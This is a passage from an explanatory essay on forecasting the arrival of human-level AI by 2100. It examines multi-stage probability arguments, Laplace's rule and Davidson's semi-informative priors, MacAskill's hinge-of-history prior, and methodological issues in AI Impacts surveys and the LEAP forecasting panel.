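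These limits apply to current methods. None of them is fundamental at the human level, since the brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less text than any language model. A slowdown in spending would therefore lower the yearly chance of arrival after about 2030, but researchers would still have the seventy years to the end of the century to search for more efficient methods.

AI itself might offset the diminishing returns by doing the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, although code is only one input to research. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how researchers compare the two forces:

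*r* = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

In simple models with fixed hardware, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires. If *r* is below 1, progress fades. Algorithms that work better at larger scale inflate estimates of *r*. In Davidson's invented example, a company calculates that its new algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient as its old ones, but at the previous year's scale they are only 2.5 times as efficient. Converted to growth rates, this difference lowers *r* by about a quarter. Davidson thinks the error in practice is small. The exact value of *r* matters less for a forecast to 2100 than for the debate about an intelligence explosion, because even with *r* below 1, progress can continue whenever people add more chips or researchers.

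### Multiplying the stages

The lowest well-known estimate comes from a different kind of structural argument. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders's entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, lists ten steps that would all have to succeed by 2043 to produce AI that can do nearly all human work, including physical work, for $25 an hour or less. It estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

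| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| The systems can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies produce cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
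| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The arithmetic is correct, and the list is a useful reminder that transforming the economy takes much more than a working algorithm. But multiplying the probabilities of many stages tends to produce a small number, whatever the subject. Ten stages must average more than 93% each for their product to exceed one half, and few people feel comfortable assigning ten probabilities that high.

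The method is sound if each probability is conditional on all the earlier successes, but such probabilities are very hard to estimate by intuition. In a simple example, the world is equally likely to be favourable to AI, with a 95% chance of success at each of ten steps, or unfavourable, with a 25% chance at each. Each step considered alone has a 60% chance, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.6%. The correct answer is about 30%, because the favourable world has a 60% chance of passing all ten steps and accounts for half of the cases. Once the first step has succeeded, the probability of the second is 80%, and the probability for each later step rises towards 95% with each further success. A forecaster who used 60% for every step would underestimate the overall probability by a factor of about fifty.

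Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that the probabilities had to be conditional, but they may not have adjusted them enough. If researchers had invented human-level algorithms that learn faster than people, investors would put large sums into chips, power stations and robots, and AI would help to design all three. The 46% and 60% given to those steps therefore seem too low to me. The lowest number in the table, the 16% for running costs, depends on how much computation a human-level machine needs, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to it as well. Multiplying the probabilities also leaves out alternative routes. For example, expensive early systems might lower the cost of later ones, so the price could still be met even if the direct route failed.

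The definition also explains some of the low result. A forecast of when a machine could do intellectual work doesn't need to include robots or a massive expansion of chip production. Removing those two steps and treating the first two in the list as certain raises the product from 0.4% to 6%. That is still low, so the disagreement with more optimistic forecasters is mostly about running costs and possible disruptions.

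The argument implies very little about 2100. It gives no reason to assume a constant rate, which would turn 0.4% over the twenty years to 2043 into about 1.5% by the end of the century. Most of the ten steps depend on how much time is available. A war that sets chip production back by ten years could easily prevent the machines from arriving by 2043 without affecting whether they arrive by 2100, and robots and power stations that can't be ready in twenty years may well be ready in seventy-seven. Regulation is the main exception, since a ban could in principle last. Someone could therefore accept all ten probabilities for 2043 and still think the machines will probably arrive by 2100.

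## Base rates from the history of AI research

All the structural forecasts depend on a disputed claim about what a thinking machine requires. A forecaster can avoid such claims by ignoring how AI works and considering only how long people have tried to build human-level machine intelligence without success. The attempt began in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field. This method is about as pure an outside view as a forecaster can take, but the forecast still depends heavily on a number chosen in advance.

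### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any sunrises are observed.

For AI, each year is a trial with an unknown chance *p* of success. If we knew *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaged over all values of *p* from 0 to 1, this comes to 1/(*n* + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing 1/(*n* + 2) by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that the next year fails too, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The chance that it succeeds is therefore

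1/(*n* + 2)

After the 70 yearly failures from 1957 to 2026, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 72. The chance of failure in every one of the next *m* years is the product of the yearly chances of failure, which simplifies to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), where *n* is the number of failures so far. For the 74 years to the end of 2100, this is 71/145, or 49%, so the chance of success by then is 51%.

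It would be remarkable to get a majority from so little information, and there is a catch. By the same rule, people in 1956 should have expected to succeed within one year with a probability of 50%, and within ten years with a probability of 91%. Ambitious research almost never goes that fast. The ten-year figure even depends on the unit of time, since it rises to 99% if each trial is a month. (The forecast from 2026 to 2100 stays at 51% either way.)

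### The first-trial probability

In 2021 Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, generalised the rule by letting the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, *f*. This is the chance of success in the first year of effort, before anyone has seen a failure. Instead of treating all values of *p* as equally likely, the forecaster weights them in proportion to (1 − *p*)^(1/*f* − 2), which favours low values when *f* is small. The chance of success in the next year becomes 1/(*n* + 1/*f*), and the chance of no success in *m* further years after *n* failures is

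(*n* + 1/*f* − 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1/*f* − 1)

Setting *f* to 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. At the start, the forecaster saw even odds of success within 1/*f* − 1 years. With *f* at 1/300, this median wait was 299 years in 1956. Each year without success adds a year to the median remaining wait, so by the end of 2026 it is 369 years.

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2026, judged in 1956 | Chance by 2100, judged in 2026 | Chance by 2126, judged in 2026 |
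|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 99% | 51% | 58% |
| 1/50 | 59% | 38% | 46% |
| 1/100 | 41% | 30% | 37% |
| 1/300 | 19% | 17% | 21% |
| 1/1000 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 9% |

The probability of success by 2100 exceeds one half only if *f* is more than 1/5. Someone who assumed *f* = 1/5 in 1956 would have been 95% sure of success by 2026. Over a century from today, the threshold drops to 1/31, but that value would still have given a 70% chance of success by 2026.

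The record of failure helps to choose between these values only at the optimistic end. Seventy failures in a row had a 1.4% chance if *f* was 1/2, Laplace's value, and an 81% chance if it was 1/300. A forecaster who began with equal confidence in the two would now give 1/2 a probability of less than 2%. The same failures had a 59% chance if *f* was 1/100 and a 93% chance if it was 1/1000, so they do little to distinguish those values, even though 1/100 gives almost five times as high a probability of arrival by 2100. Choosing 1/300 is equivalent to using Laplace's rule and adding 298 imaginary years of failure, about four times as many as the 70 real ones.

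Laplace's 51% also falls sharply if human-level machine intelligence might be impossible. A comment on *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum discussion of Davidson's work, describes someone who starts with 80% confidence in Laplace's rule and 20% in impossibility. Under the rule they expected success almost immediately, so each failure strongly supports impossibility. By 2026 they should be about 95% sure that such machines are impossible, and their probability of arrival by 2100 is below 3%. If they start with a first-year chance of success of 1/300 instead of Laplace's value, allowing for impossibility only lowers the probability of arrival by 2100 from 17% to 13%.

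### Comparable projects

Davidson chose *f* by looking at other technologies. The report defines its target, AGI, as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human. Someone isolated since 1956 who has heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and whether it has produced AGI could still use general knowledge about how long ambitious research takes.

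| Reference class | Value of *f* it suggests | Chance by 2100, judged in 2026 | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious research field is trying to build | 1/300 (conservative) to 1/50 (optimistic) | 17% to 38% | Most informative |
| Technology that transforms work and society | At most 1/130 | At most 27% | Somewhat informative |
| Other high-impact technologies that researchers are pursuing | At most 1/100 | At most 30% | Weakly informative |
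| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 24% | Least informative |

Davidson listed 11 ambitious scientific and technical achievements, which took a median of 75 years. If human-level AI had the same median, *f* would be 1/76 and the chance of its arrival by 2100 would be 34%. But all 11 were successes, and a fair sample would also include goals that researchers pursued for decades and abandoned. The conservative value of 1/300 is partly an attempt to correct for this omission.

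Technologies that transform society are much rarer. The report counts only two such changes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It assumes that the chance of another in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress, which makes one more likely now than in ancient times. The report uses the class of other high-impact technologies to check for overconfidence. If researchers are pursuing ten of them, and fewer than one is likely to arrive every twenty years, then none can have a very high chance of arriving in a given year. The figure for mathematical conjectures comes from AI Impacts, which found that an unsolved conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year.

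Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the best guess, and called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak, which seems right. Reviewers suggested other reference classes, such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would have given much lower values. The report proposes testing the method on a list of things that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century. Such a test would be more useful than another reference class because it would include the expectations that failed.

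### Start dates and clocks

The forecaster also has to decide when to start counting failures. The natural choice is 1956, but Davidson also considered 2000, roughly when $1 billion could first buy a machine as fast as the brain. If earlier attempts never had enough computing power to succeed, we learn little from their failure. Two optimistic but arguable choices, a start in 2000 and an *f* of 1/50 (about the highest value Davidson considers defensible), bring the chance by 2100 to 49.7%.

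The estimates fall if the count of failures starts in 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then. If every year counts equally, Laplace's rule gives only a 1% chance by 2100, but a year in the Bronze Age contained far less technological progress than a year today. When Davidson weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counted for between 139 and 220 modern years. Adding these failures lowers the result from 51% to between 20% and 26% for Laplace's rule, and from 17% to between 11% and 13% for an *f* of 1/300. A given number of past failures changes the result less when the starting probability is lower.

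Calendar years are also a poor measure of effort, since a year with ten thousand researchers should count for more than a year with ten. Davidson therefore tried two other measures. One counts each 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI. The number of American researchers across all fields grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and Davidson treats a year of growth at that rate as one ordinary year of progress. AI publications had been growing by about 11% a year, so each calendar year counted as more than two ordinary years, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 8%.

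The other clock counts percentage increases in the computation used to train the largest AI system. On this clock, the central estimate of the probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2036 was 15%. Both clocks count percentage increases because inputs have diminishing returns.

Davidson combined the clocks, giving each an initial weight of 30% and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI can't exist. The weights then shifted towards the versions that had assigned the highest probability to the lack of success so far. The central result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. The distribution described in Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) has a median after 2100. The low estimate for 2100 was 5%, which assumed an *f* of 1/1000, no computation clock and a 20% initial weight on impossibility. The high estimate was 35%, which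 assumed an *f* of 1/100, faster growth and mostly late start dates.

One objection is that the chance of success is not the same every year. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because too many earlier steps were missing. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several separate parts, without changing the chance of success within the first hundred years. Those models gave lower probabilities for the early decades and slightly higher ones for the period up to 2036. With an *f* of 1/300, requiring two parts raised the figure for 2036 from 4.2% to 5.4%. The two figures are similar because the forecaster doesn't know how many parts remain. If we knew that three unrelated parts were still missing, and applied Laplace's rule to each, the chance of having all three by 2100 would be 0.51³, or about 13%.

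### When computation grows quickly

Open Philanthropy's summary of the report gives a simple version of the computation clock, in which a 20% increase in the largest training run counts as one ordinary year. The 20% figure comes from research on image recognition, where a 1% increase in researchers seemed to help about as much as a 5% increase in computation. The largest training run in 2020 was for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and used about 3 × 10²³ operations, roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ times as many as a dollar could buy in 1956. Growing by that much takes 223 increases of 20%, so by this clock AI research had failed for 223 years by 2020, compared with 64 calendar years since 1956.

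Assuming 10²⁶ operations for 2026, which may be too low, the largest run uses over 300 times as many as GPT-3 did. This growth adds the equivalent of another 32 ordinary years of failure in six calendar years. Davidson's conservative scenario had the largest run reaching about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in 2036. Measured in 20% steps, three-quarters of the growth it projected over sixteen years has already happened.

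The effect on the forecast depends on the deadline. The calculations below use an *f* of 1/300. They base growth to 2030 on Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, and growth to 2100 on the report's central assumptions about spending and prices, which imply a run of about 3 × 10³⁵ operations.

| Deadline | 20% steps still to come | Chance by the computation clock | Chance by the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
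| 2030 | 42 | 7% | 1% |
| 2100 | 120 | 18% | 17% |

Rapid growth in computation therefore makes early arrival much more likely but hardly changes the forecast for 2100, because it has added many failed trials to the past as well as adding trials to the future. With the same endpoint, the computation clock gave 23% for 2100 when judged in 2020. The last six years have lowered that result by about five percentage points, compared with only one for the calendar clock. For the computation clock to give a probability of 50% at this value of *f*, the largest training run would have to grow by a factor of nearly 10⁴⁴.

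Davidson also considered a version that assumes a floor and a likely ceiling on the computation AGI needs, and it gives a much higher answer. The floor is the 10²¹ operations that a brain performs in about two weeks, and the ceiling is Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹. The forecaster puts 20% of the probability above the ceiling and divides the rest equally among the twenty tenfold increases between the two, which gives 4% to each. AI companies have been through five of these increases without success, leaving 80% of the probability. If the largest run reached 10³⁶ operations by 2100, it would cover ten more, which hold 40%, so the chance of success would be 40/80, or one half. The failures and the clock are the same as before, so the higher answer comes from assuming that AGI probably needs no more computation than evolution did. That is a structural argument, so the forecaster is no longer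 ignoring how AI works.

The report explains how to update its estimate as years pass without AGI. If its 2020 growth forecasts are left unchanged, ruling out AGI through 2025 lowers the estimated probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Newer growth figures would raise it again. The researcher clock is harder to update now that AI does some of the work it was meant to count. It would be a bigger problem if Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman were right that AGI has already arrived, since the record would then contain a success. AGI has not arrived by Davidson's demanding definition, as the models' failures at Epoch AI's office work show.

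### The unlikelihood of a special century

Counting centuries instead of research projects gives a much lower base rate. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) examines the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live. He defines influence as the expected good someone can do by spending a given amount of resources directly rather than investing them for later. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, an enormous number of people will live, and very few of them can be among the most influential. Before looking at any evidence, we should therefore think it extremely unlikely that we are. In the published version, MacAskill (2022) concludes that the evidence isn't strong enough to overcome that low prior probability.

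The argument bears on AI because some people expect superhuman machines to settle the whole future of civilisation. If that is right, a low probability of living in the decisive century limits the probability that the machines arrive in it:

P(arrival this century) × P(decisive, if they arrive) ≤ P(this century is decisive)

If this century has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive, and arrival would make it decisive with a probability of 25%, then the chance of arrival is at most 0.4%, far below Davidson's range.

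In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky discusses base rates in terms of the burden of proof. People often reject a claim as too wild because a simple way of looking at it makes it seem very unlikely. For example, a founder may have good reasons to think their start-up will be the next Google, but very few start-ups come close. That low success rate gives a starting probability, and the founder's reasons have to be strong enough to overcome it.

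Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replies that ours is not a randomly chosen century. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than about 80 more centuries. He thinks there might be a 10% chance that people launch a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries. That gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one.

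Karnofsky put the probability that this is the most important century at 15% to 30%, so he conceded that a gap of about a hundredfold remained. To raise a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to that range, the evidence would have to be about 180 to 430 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. That is a high standard for arguments about the far future, but it applies only to the claim that this century is decisive.

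The argument is much weaker against arrival itself. By MacAskill's definition, a century in which the machines arrived but nobody could affect the outcome would not be especially influential. A sceptic could give arrival by 2100 a probability of 50%, keep the chance of a decisive century at 1 in 1,000, and conclude that arrival has only a 0.2% chance of being decisive. Many people who expect human-level AI would find that figure absurdly low, but they would be disagreeing about the machines' effects, not about whether anyone can build them. *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (Mogensen, 2022) also finds unresolved ambiguities in MacAskill's definition and rejects both main arguments that this century is not special.

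Davidson's reference classes are a better starting point for forecasting arrival itself, because they concern what research programmes achieve. Karnofsky used them this way, and thought that, given the report's 20% probability of arrival by 2100, his own estimate of two-thirds didn't carry an enormous burden of proof. Going from 20% to two-thirds requires evidence that is eight times as likely if the machines arrive by 2100 as if they don't.

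### From base rate to forecast

Such a base rate shows how little the long record of failure proves. With an *f* of 1/300, seventy years of failed attempts lower the yearly chance of success only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. That drop is too small to support the argument, sometimes made, that success can't be near because AI researchers have been trying for so long. Anyone who arrives at a very low probability must have thought the problem extremely hard to begin with, or have other evidence.

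The base rate also determines how strong the other evidence must be to raise the probability of arrival by 2100 to 50%. A forecaster who starts from 17% needs evidence that favours arrival by a factor of about five. The factor is less than two from Davidson's high estimate of 35%, and nineteen from the low estimate of 5%.

The isolated forecaster doesn't know that AI can now solve research-level mathematics, or that it still does ordinary office tasks badly. Suppose progress like this would have happened by 2026 in half of the possible futures in which human-level machines arrive by 2100, and in a tenth of those in which they don't. The progress is then five times as likely if they arrive, which raises a probability of 17% to 50%. A tenth may be too low, because computers beat the world's best chess players without coming close to general intelligence, and much of today's progress might be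 similarly narrow. Using a quarter instead gives only 29%. But current AI does many kinds of intellectual work, and a factor of five or more seems reasonable. A factor of nineteen would be much harder to defend, so the choice of *f* still matters after the forecaster has looked at the evidence.

A forecaster who uses the computation clock has already allowed for the growth of training runs, and would count the same evidence twice by treating every benchmark gain that resulted from that growth as a separate reason for optimism. Direct evidence can also move near and distant forecasts in opposite directions. If today's models clearly can't run a company, the chance of success next year should be below the base rate, even if their rapid improvement raises the chance of success by 2100.

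A base rate is unnecessary when the direct evidence is good enough. Davidson gives the example of the next iPhone. Once Apple has announced the release date, nobody would estimate it from reference classes. No evidence about the arrival of human-level AI is that direct.

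## Surveys of researchers and forecasting panels

AI researchers and practised forecasters can weigh trends, structural arguments and base rates together with what they have seen at work. Since 2012, several groups have asked thousands of them when they expect human-level machine intelligence. In most of the answers, the probability that it arrives by 2100 is well above one half. The main exception is a question about automating every occupation. The answers should be nearly the same as for a question about automating every task, but in the largest survey the median year for occupations was 69 years later.

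### Surveys from 2012 to 2023

Müller and Bostrom polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts ran its first survey in 2016 and repeated it in 2022 and 2023. Zhang and colleagues polled a similar population in 2019.

| Survey | People who took part | Median year for human-level machine intelligence | Median year for full automation of labour |
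|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 2040 to 2050 | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 2060 | Not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Respondents differed widely, even though the three medians are all around 2060. In 2016, researchers from Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years and those from North America in about 74. Grace and colleagues found that people with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave earlier dates in all three AI Impacts surveys. It seems unlikely that the two groups know different enough things about AI to justify a 44-year gap, so culture or temperament probably explains much of it.

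The 2023 survey is the largest. Grace and colleagues contacted everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and collected the answers in October 2023, less than a year after the launch of ChatGPT. The 1,714 people who forecast HLMI gave a 10% chance of it arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 774 who forecast the full automation of labour gave a 10% chance of it by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

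The median year for HLMI had moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months since the previous survey. Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. Faster progress brings distant events forward by more years than near ones, but that explains only part of the gap. Cutting the wait for HLMI from 37 years to 24 implies progress about one and a half times as fast, which should bring a task eight years away forward by almost three years. Of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later by 2023, even though HLMI had moved 14 years earlier. The researchers don't seem to have based their HLMI dates on the tasks they expected AI to master first, and a general change of mood after ChatGPT would fit these results better.

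The survey also contained an indirect forecast. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. An area that had covered a third of the distance in ten years, for example, would need another 20 years at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, a little less than the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI when asked directly. It assumes no acceleration, although 60% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area and only 17% thought it had been faster in the first. The projection extrapolates from guesses rather than measurements, and it covers single areas of AI, such as speech recognition, which could reach human level long before machines could do everything.

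### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the HLMI or labour questions, so the 69-year gap between the answers comes from the questions rather than from differences between the two groups. The gap also appeared in the 2016 survey, at 75 years, and in the 2022 survey, at 104 years.

Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but that can't explain much of the difference between the answers. Suppose the labour curve stands at 20% in 2047, when the HLMI curve reaches 50%. Disruptions alone would account for the difference only if respondents saw a 60% chance of one severe enough to prevent automation by then, and few people expect anything like that.

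The order of the questions seems more important. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it, so they had a very hard case in mind when they reached the final question. "Every task" in the HLMI question also includes the hardest task, but the question doesn't prompt respondents to look for it, and someone who pictures typical office work will give an earlier date.

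AI Impacts could test this by asking respondents about the same list of occupations before the HLMI question. Until someone does, the labour forecast deserves more weight than it usually gets, because its respondents had at least considered concrete jobs. But fewer than half as many people answered the labour question as the HLMI question, and its median depends more on the method AI Impacts used to fill in the years respondents hadn't forecast.

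### Asking for years or for probabilities

The surveys gave half of the respondents set probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for probabilities. A person with a clear forecast would give answers on the same curve either way. In 2023, those asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, at about 2040, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, at about 2057. Asking for probabilities also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

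Asking respondents for years may push sceptics towards early dates, because they have to name a year by which they would be 90% sure of HLMI, which assumes that such a year exists. If they are asked for probabilities at fixed dates instead, they can write 10% next to the most distant one. But fixed dates may also bias answers, because someone with no firm view might choose a low number for ten years, a middling one for twenty and a high one for fifty, whatever the question was. Neither format is clearly better, and mixing them gives a date between the two without removing either bias.

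The format with fixed years can also make long forecasts highly sensitive to small differences in the early answers. If someone's last answer is for 50 years ahead and is below 50%, the median has to come from the gamma curve that AI Impacts fits to the answers.

| Chance in 10 years | Chance in 20 years | Chance in 50 years | Median wait on a matching gamma curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 9% | 20% | 155 years |
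| 1% | 4% | 20% | 102 years |

Hardly anyone can distinguish a 1% chance of automating all labour within ten years from a 4% chance, yet here the choice moves the median by half a century. The second respondent is more sceptical about the near future but gets the earlier median, because the curve extends the faster rise between the 20th and 50th years. The 2116 median is 93 years after the survey, so it depends partly on the curve, while the HLMI median is much closer to the dates people considered.

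### Combining people who disagree

AI Impacts combined the individual curves by averaging their probabilities for each year. The published median of 2047 is the year in which this average passes 50%, and a typical researcher might name a different year. In a reanalysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski considered taking the median of the probabilities instead.

The choice between mean and median matters when opinions are far apart. Suppose five researchers put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 5%, 10%, 20%, 90% and 95%. The mean is 44% and the median is 20%. If the same five put the chance by 2100 at 20%, 70%, 90%, 99% and 100%, the mean is 76% and the median is 90%. The median is lower than the mean for 2050 and higher for 2100 because it is unaffected by how extreme the minority's estimates are. The confident minority pulls the mean up for early dates, and the sceptical minority pulls it down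 for late ones.

Adamczewski found that using medians had a large effect on the numbers, but he had very low confidence that it was an improvement. He was much more confident in using more flexible curves than the gamma, but that change had a minimal effect. The family of curve therefore seems less important than how the curves are combined. A fitted curve can still greatly affect one person's distant forecast, as in the example above.

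His other two changes concern what to report. He was moderately confident that the answers about tasks and occupations should be combined into a single forecast, because he thought both describe roughly the same event. The combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Its probability by 2100 is therefore just under 80%, although the labour forecast alone is still below 50% then. In the near term, the combined forecast gives much lower probabilities than the HLMI forecast, which passes 50% in 2047.

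Adamczewski was most confident that any summary should show the range of individual answers. The published graphs include a narrow confidence band around the average curve, which readers could easily mistake for agreement among researchers. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion. Grace and colleagues explain that it was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because more people took part. With enough respondents, it would be just as narrow if half expected HLMI in 2030 and the other half in 2200.

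### Who answers

In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey, down from 17% the year before. This response rate is normal for a survey of this size. But if people who expect human-level AI soon are more willing to respond, the survey's forecast dates will be too early.

AI Impacts paid participants and revealed little about the subject in the invitation, so that people's opinions would have less influence on whether they joined. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, and 95% of participants finished. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. This suggests that enthusiasts did not fill the sample, but it also means that most of these expert forecasts came from people who had not thought about the question very much. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who has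 led every round, argues that misunderstandings have made the survey seem less robust than it is.

By a rough calculation, nonresponse bias would have to be large to change the answer for 2100. If the 15% who responded put the chance at 80%, the other 85% would have to average less than 45% to bring the whole population below one half. A difference of 35 points between respondents and non-respondents seems unlikely, and the group's checks found no sign of a large bias. These checks can't rule it out, however, because they compare traits such as seniority and country, and nobody knows the opinions of people who never replied.

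Who counts as an expert may matter more. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies, and the group disagreed about timelines. Company researchers see unreleased models and know what is in development, but they also have money and careers invested in rapid progress and work among colleagues who expect it. A survey that finds researchers through their publications will miss some of the best-informed ones, since companies publish less than they used to.

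AI Impacts polled researchers again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". By then, one of the forecasts already looked badly out of date. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in the month the results came out.

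### The LEAP panel

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so changes in its forecasts are less likely to come from changes in the sample. Its skilled forecasters are superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional probabilities by 80% gives approximate unconditional ones. The superforecasters' median date was slightly earlier, at 2047.

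| Deadline | Probability if AGI comes before 2100 | Approximate unconditional probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

These products are approximate because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Suppose one expert gives a 100% chance that AGI will come before 2100 and a 20% chance that, if it does, it will come by 2050. A second gives 80% and 90%, and a third gives 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the three experts' probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 20%, 72% and 15%, with a median of 20%. Some other panels with the same two medians would give a figure above 40%. The error disappears if the experts rank in the same order on both probabilities. Real panellists probably come fairly close to that, so 40% is a reasonable estimate.

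LEAP's unconditional median for AGI falls in the late 2050s, about ten years after the 2023 survey's 2047 for HLMI. This is surprising because LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make AGI arrive before HLMI, and its panel had seen another two and a half years of rapid progress. LEAP also asked for years instead of probabilities, the format that gave earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

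Several differences would instead tend to make LEAP's median later than the survey's. LEAP requires a commercial product and a majority of panellists who accept it as AGI, while survey respondents only had to estimate when machines would be feasible. Respondents were also told to ignore the chance of a major disruption, and the survey's gamma curves always reach 100% eventually, whereas LEAP's experts could give a 20% chance that AGI would not arrive this century. The LEAP panel also includes economists and policy researchers, who may be more sceptical than people who build AI. No one has measured how much each difference contributes, so comparing the two medians is a poor way to tell whether experts have become more or less optimistic since 2023.

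LEAP asked its panellists in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and level 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In spring 2026 the experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two figures are different kinds of average, but some panellists apparently think that AI could matter as much as agriculture without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

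### Predicting a panel's opinion

There is no agreed test for AGI, so LEAP asks its members to predict what the panel will say. This makes the question easy to settle, but members are then forecasting the panel's opinion rather than the arrival of AGI.

An earlier LEAP question asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say that AI in 2030 most closely resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The experts' average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported as the probability of that scenario. But someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the scenario gives the same answer as someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and otherwise expects no one to, although only the second person thinks it could win a majority. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed its report to describe the answer as a prediction about the panel.

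The AGI question avoids that confusion, because it asks for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree. It still combines a forecast of AI with a forecast of how people will judge it. Panellists could recognise AGI years after it arrives, for example if they dispute whether a system beats good professionals in every office occupation. Impressive demonstrations could also persuade them too early. When Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, many people who had watched the same systems disagreed. Very few of today's panellists will be alive in 2100, so forecasts for the later decades depend partly on the standards of people who haven't joined yet.

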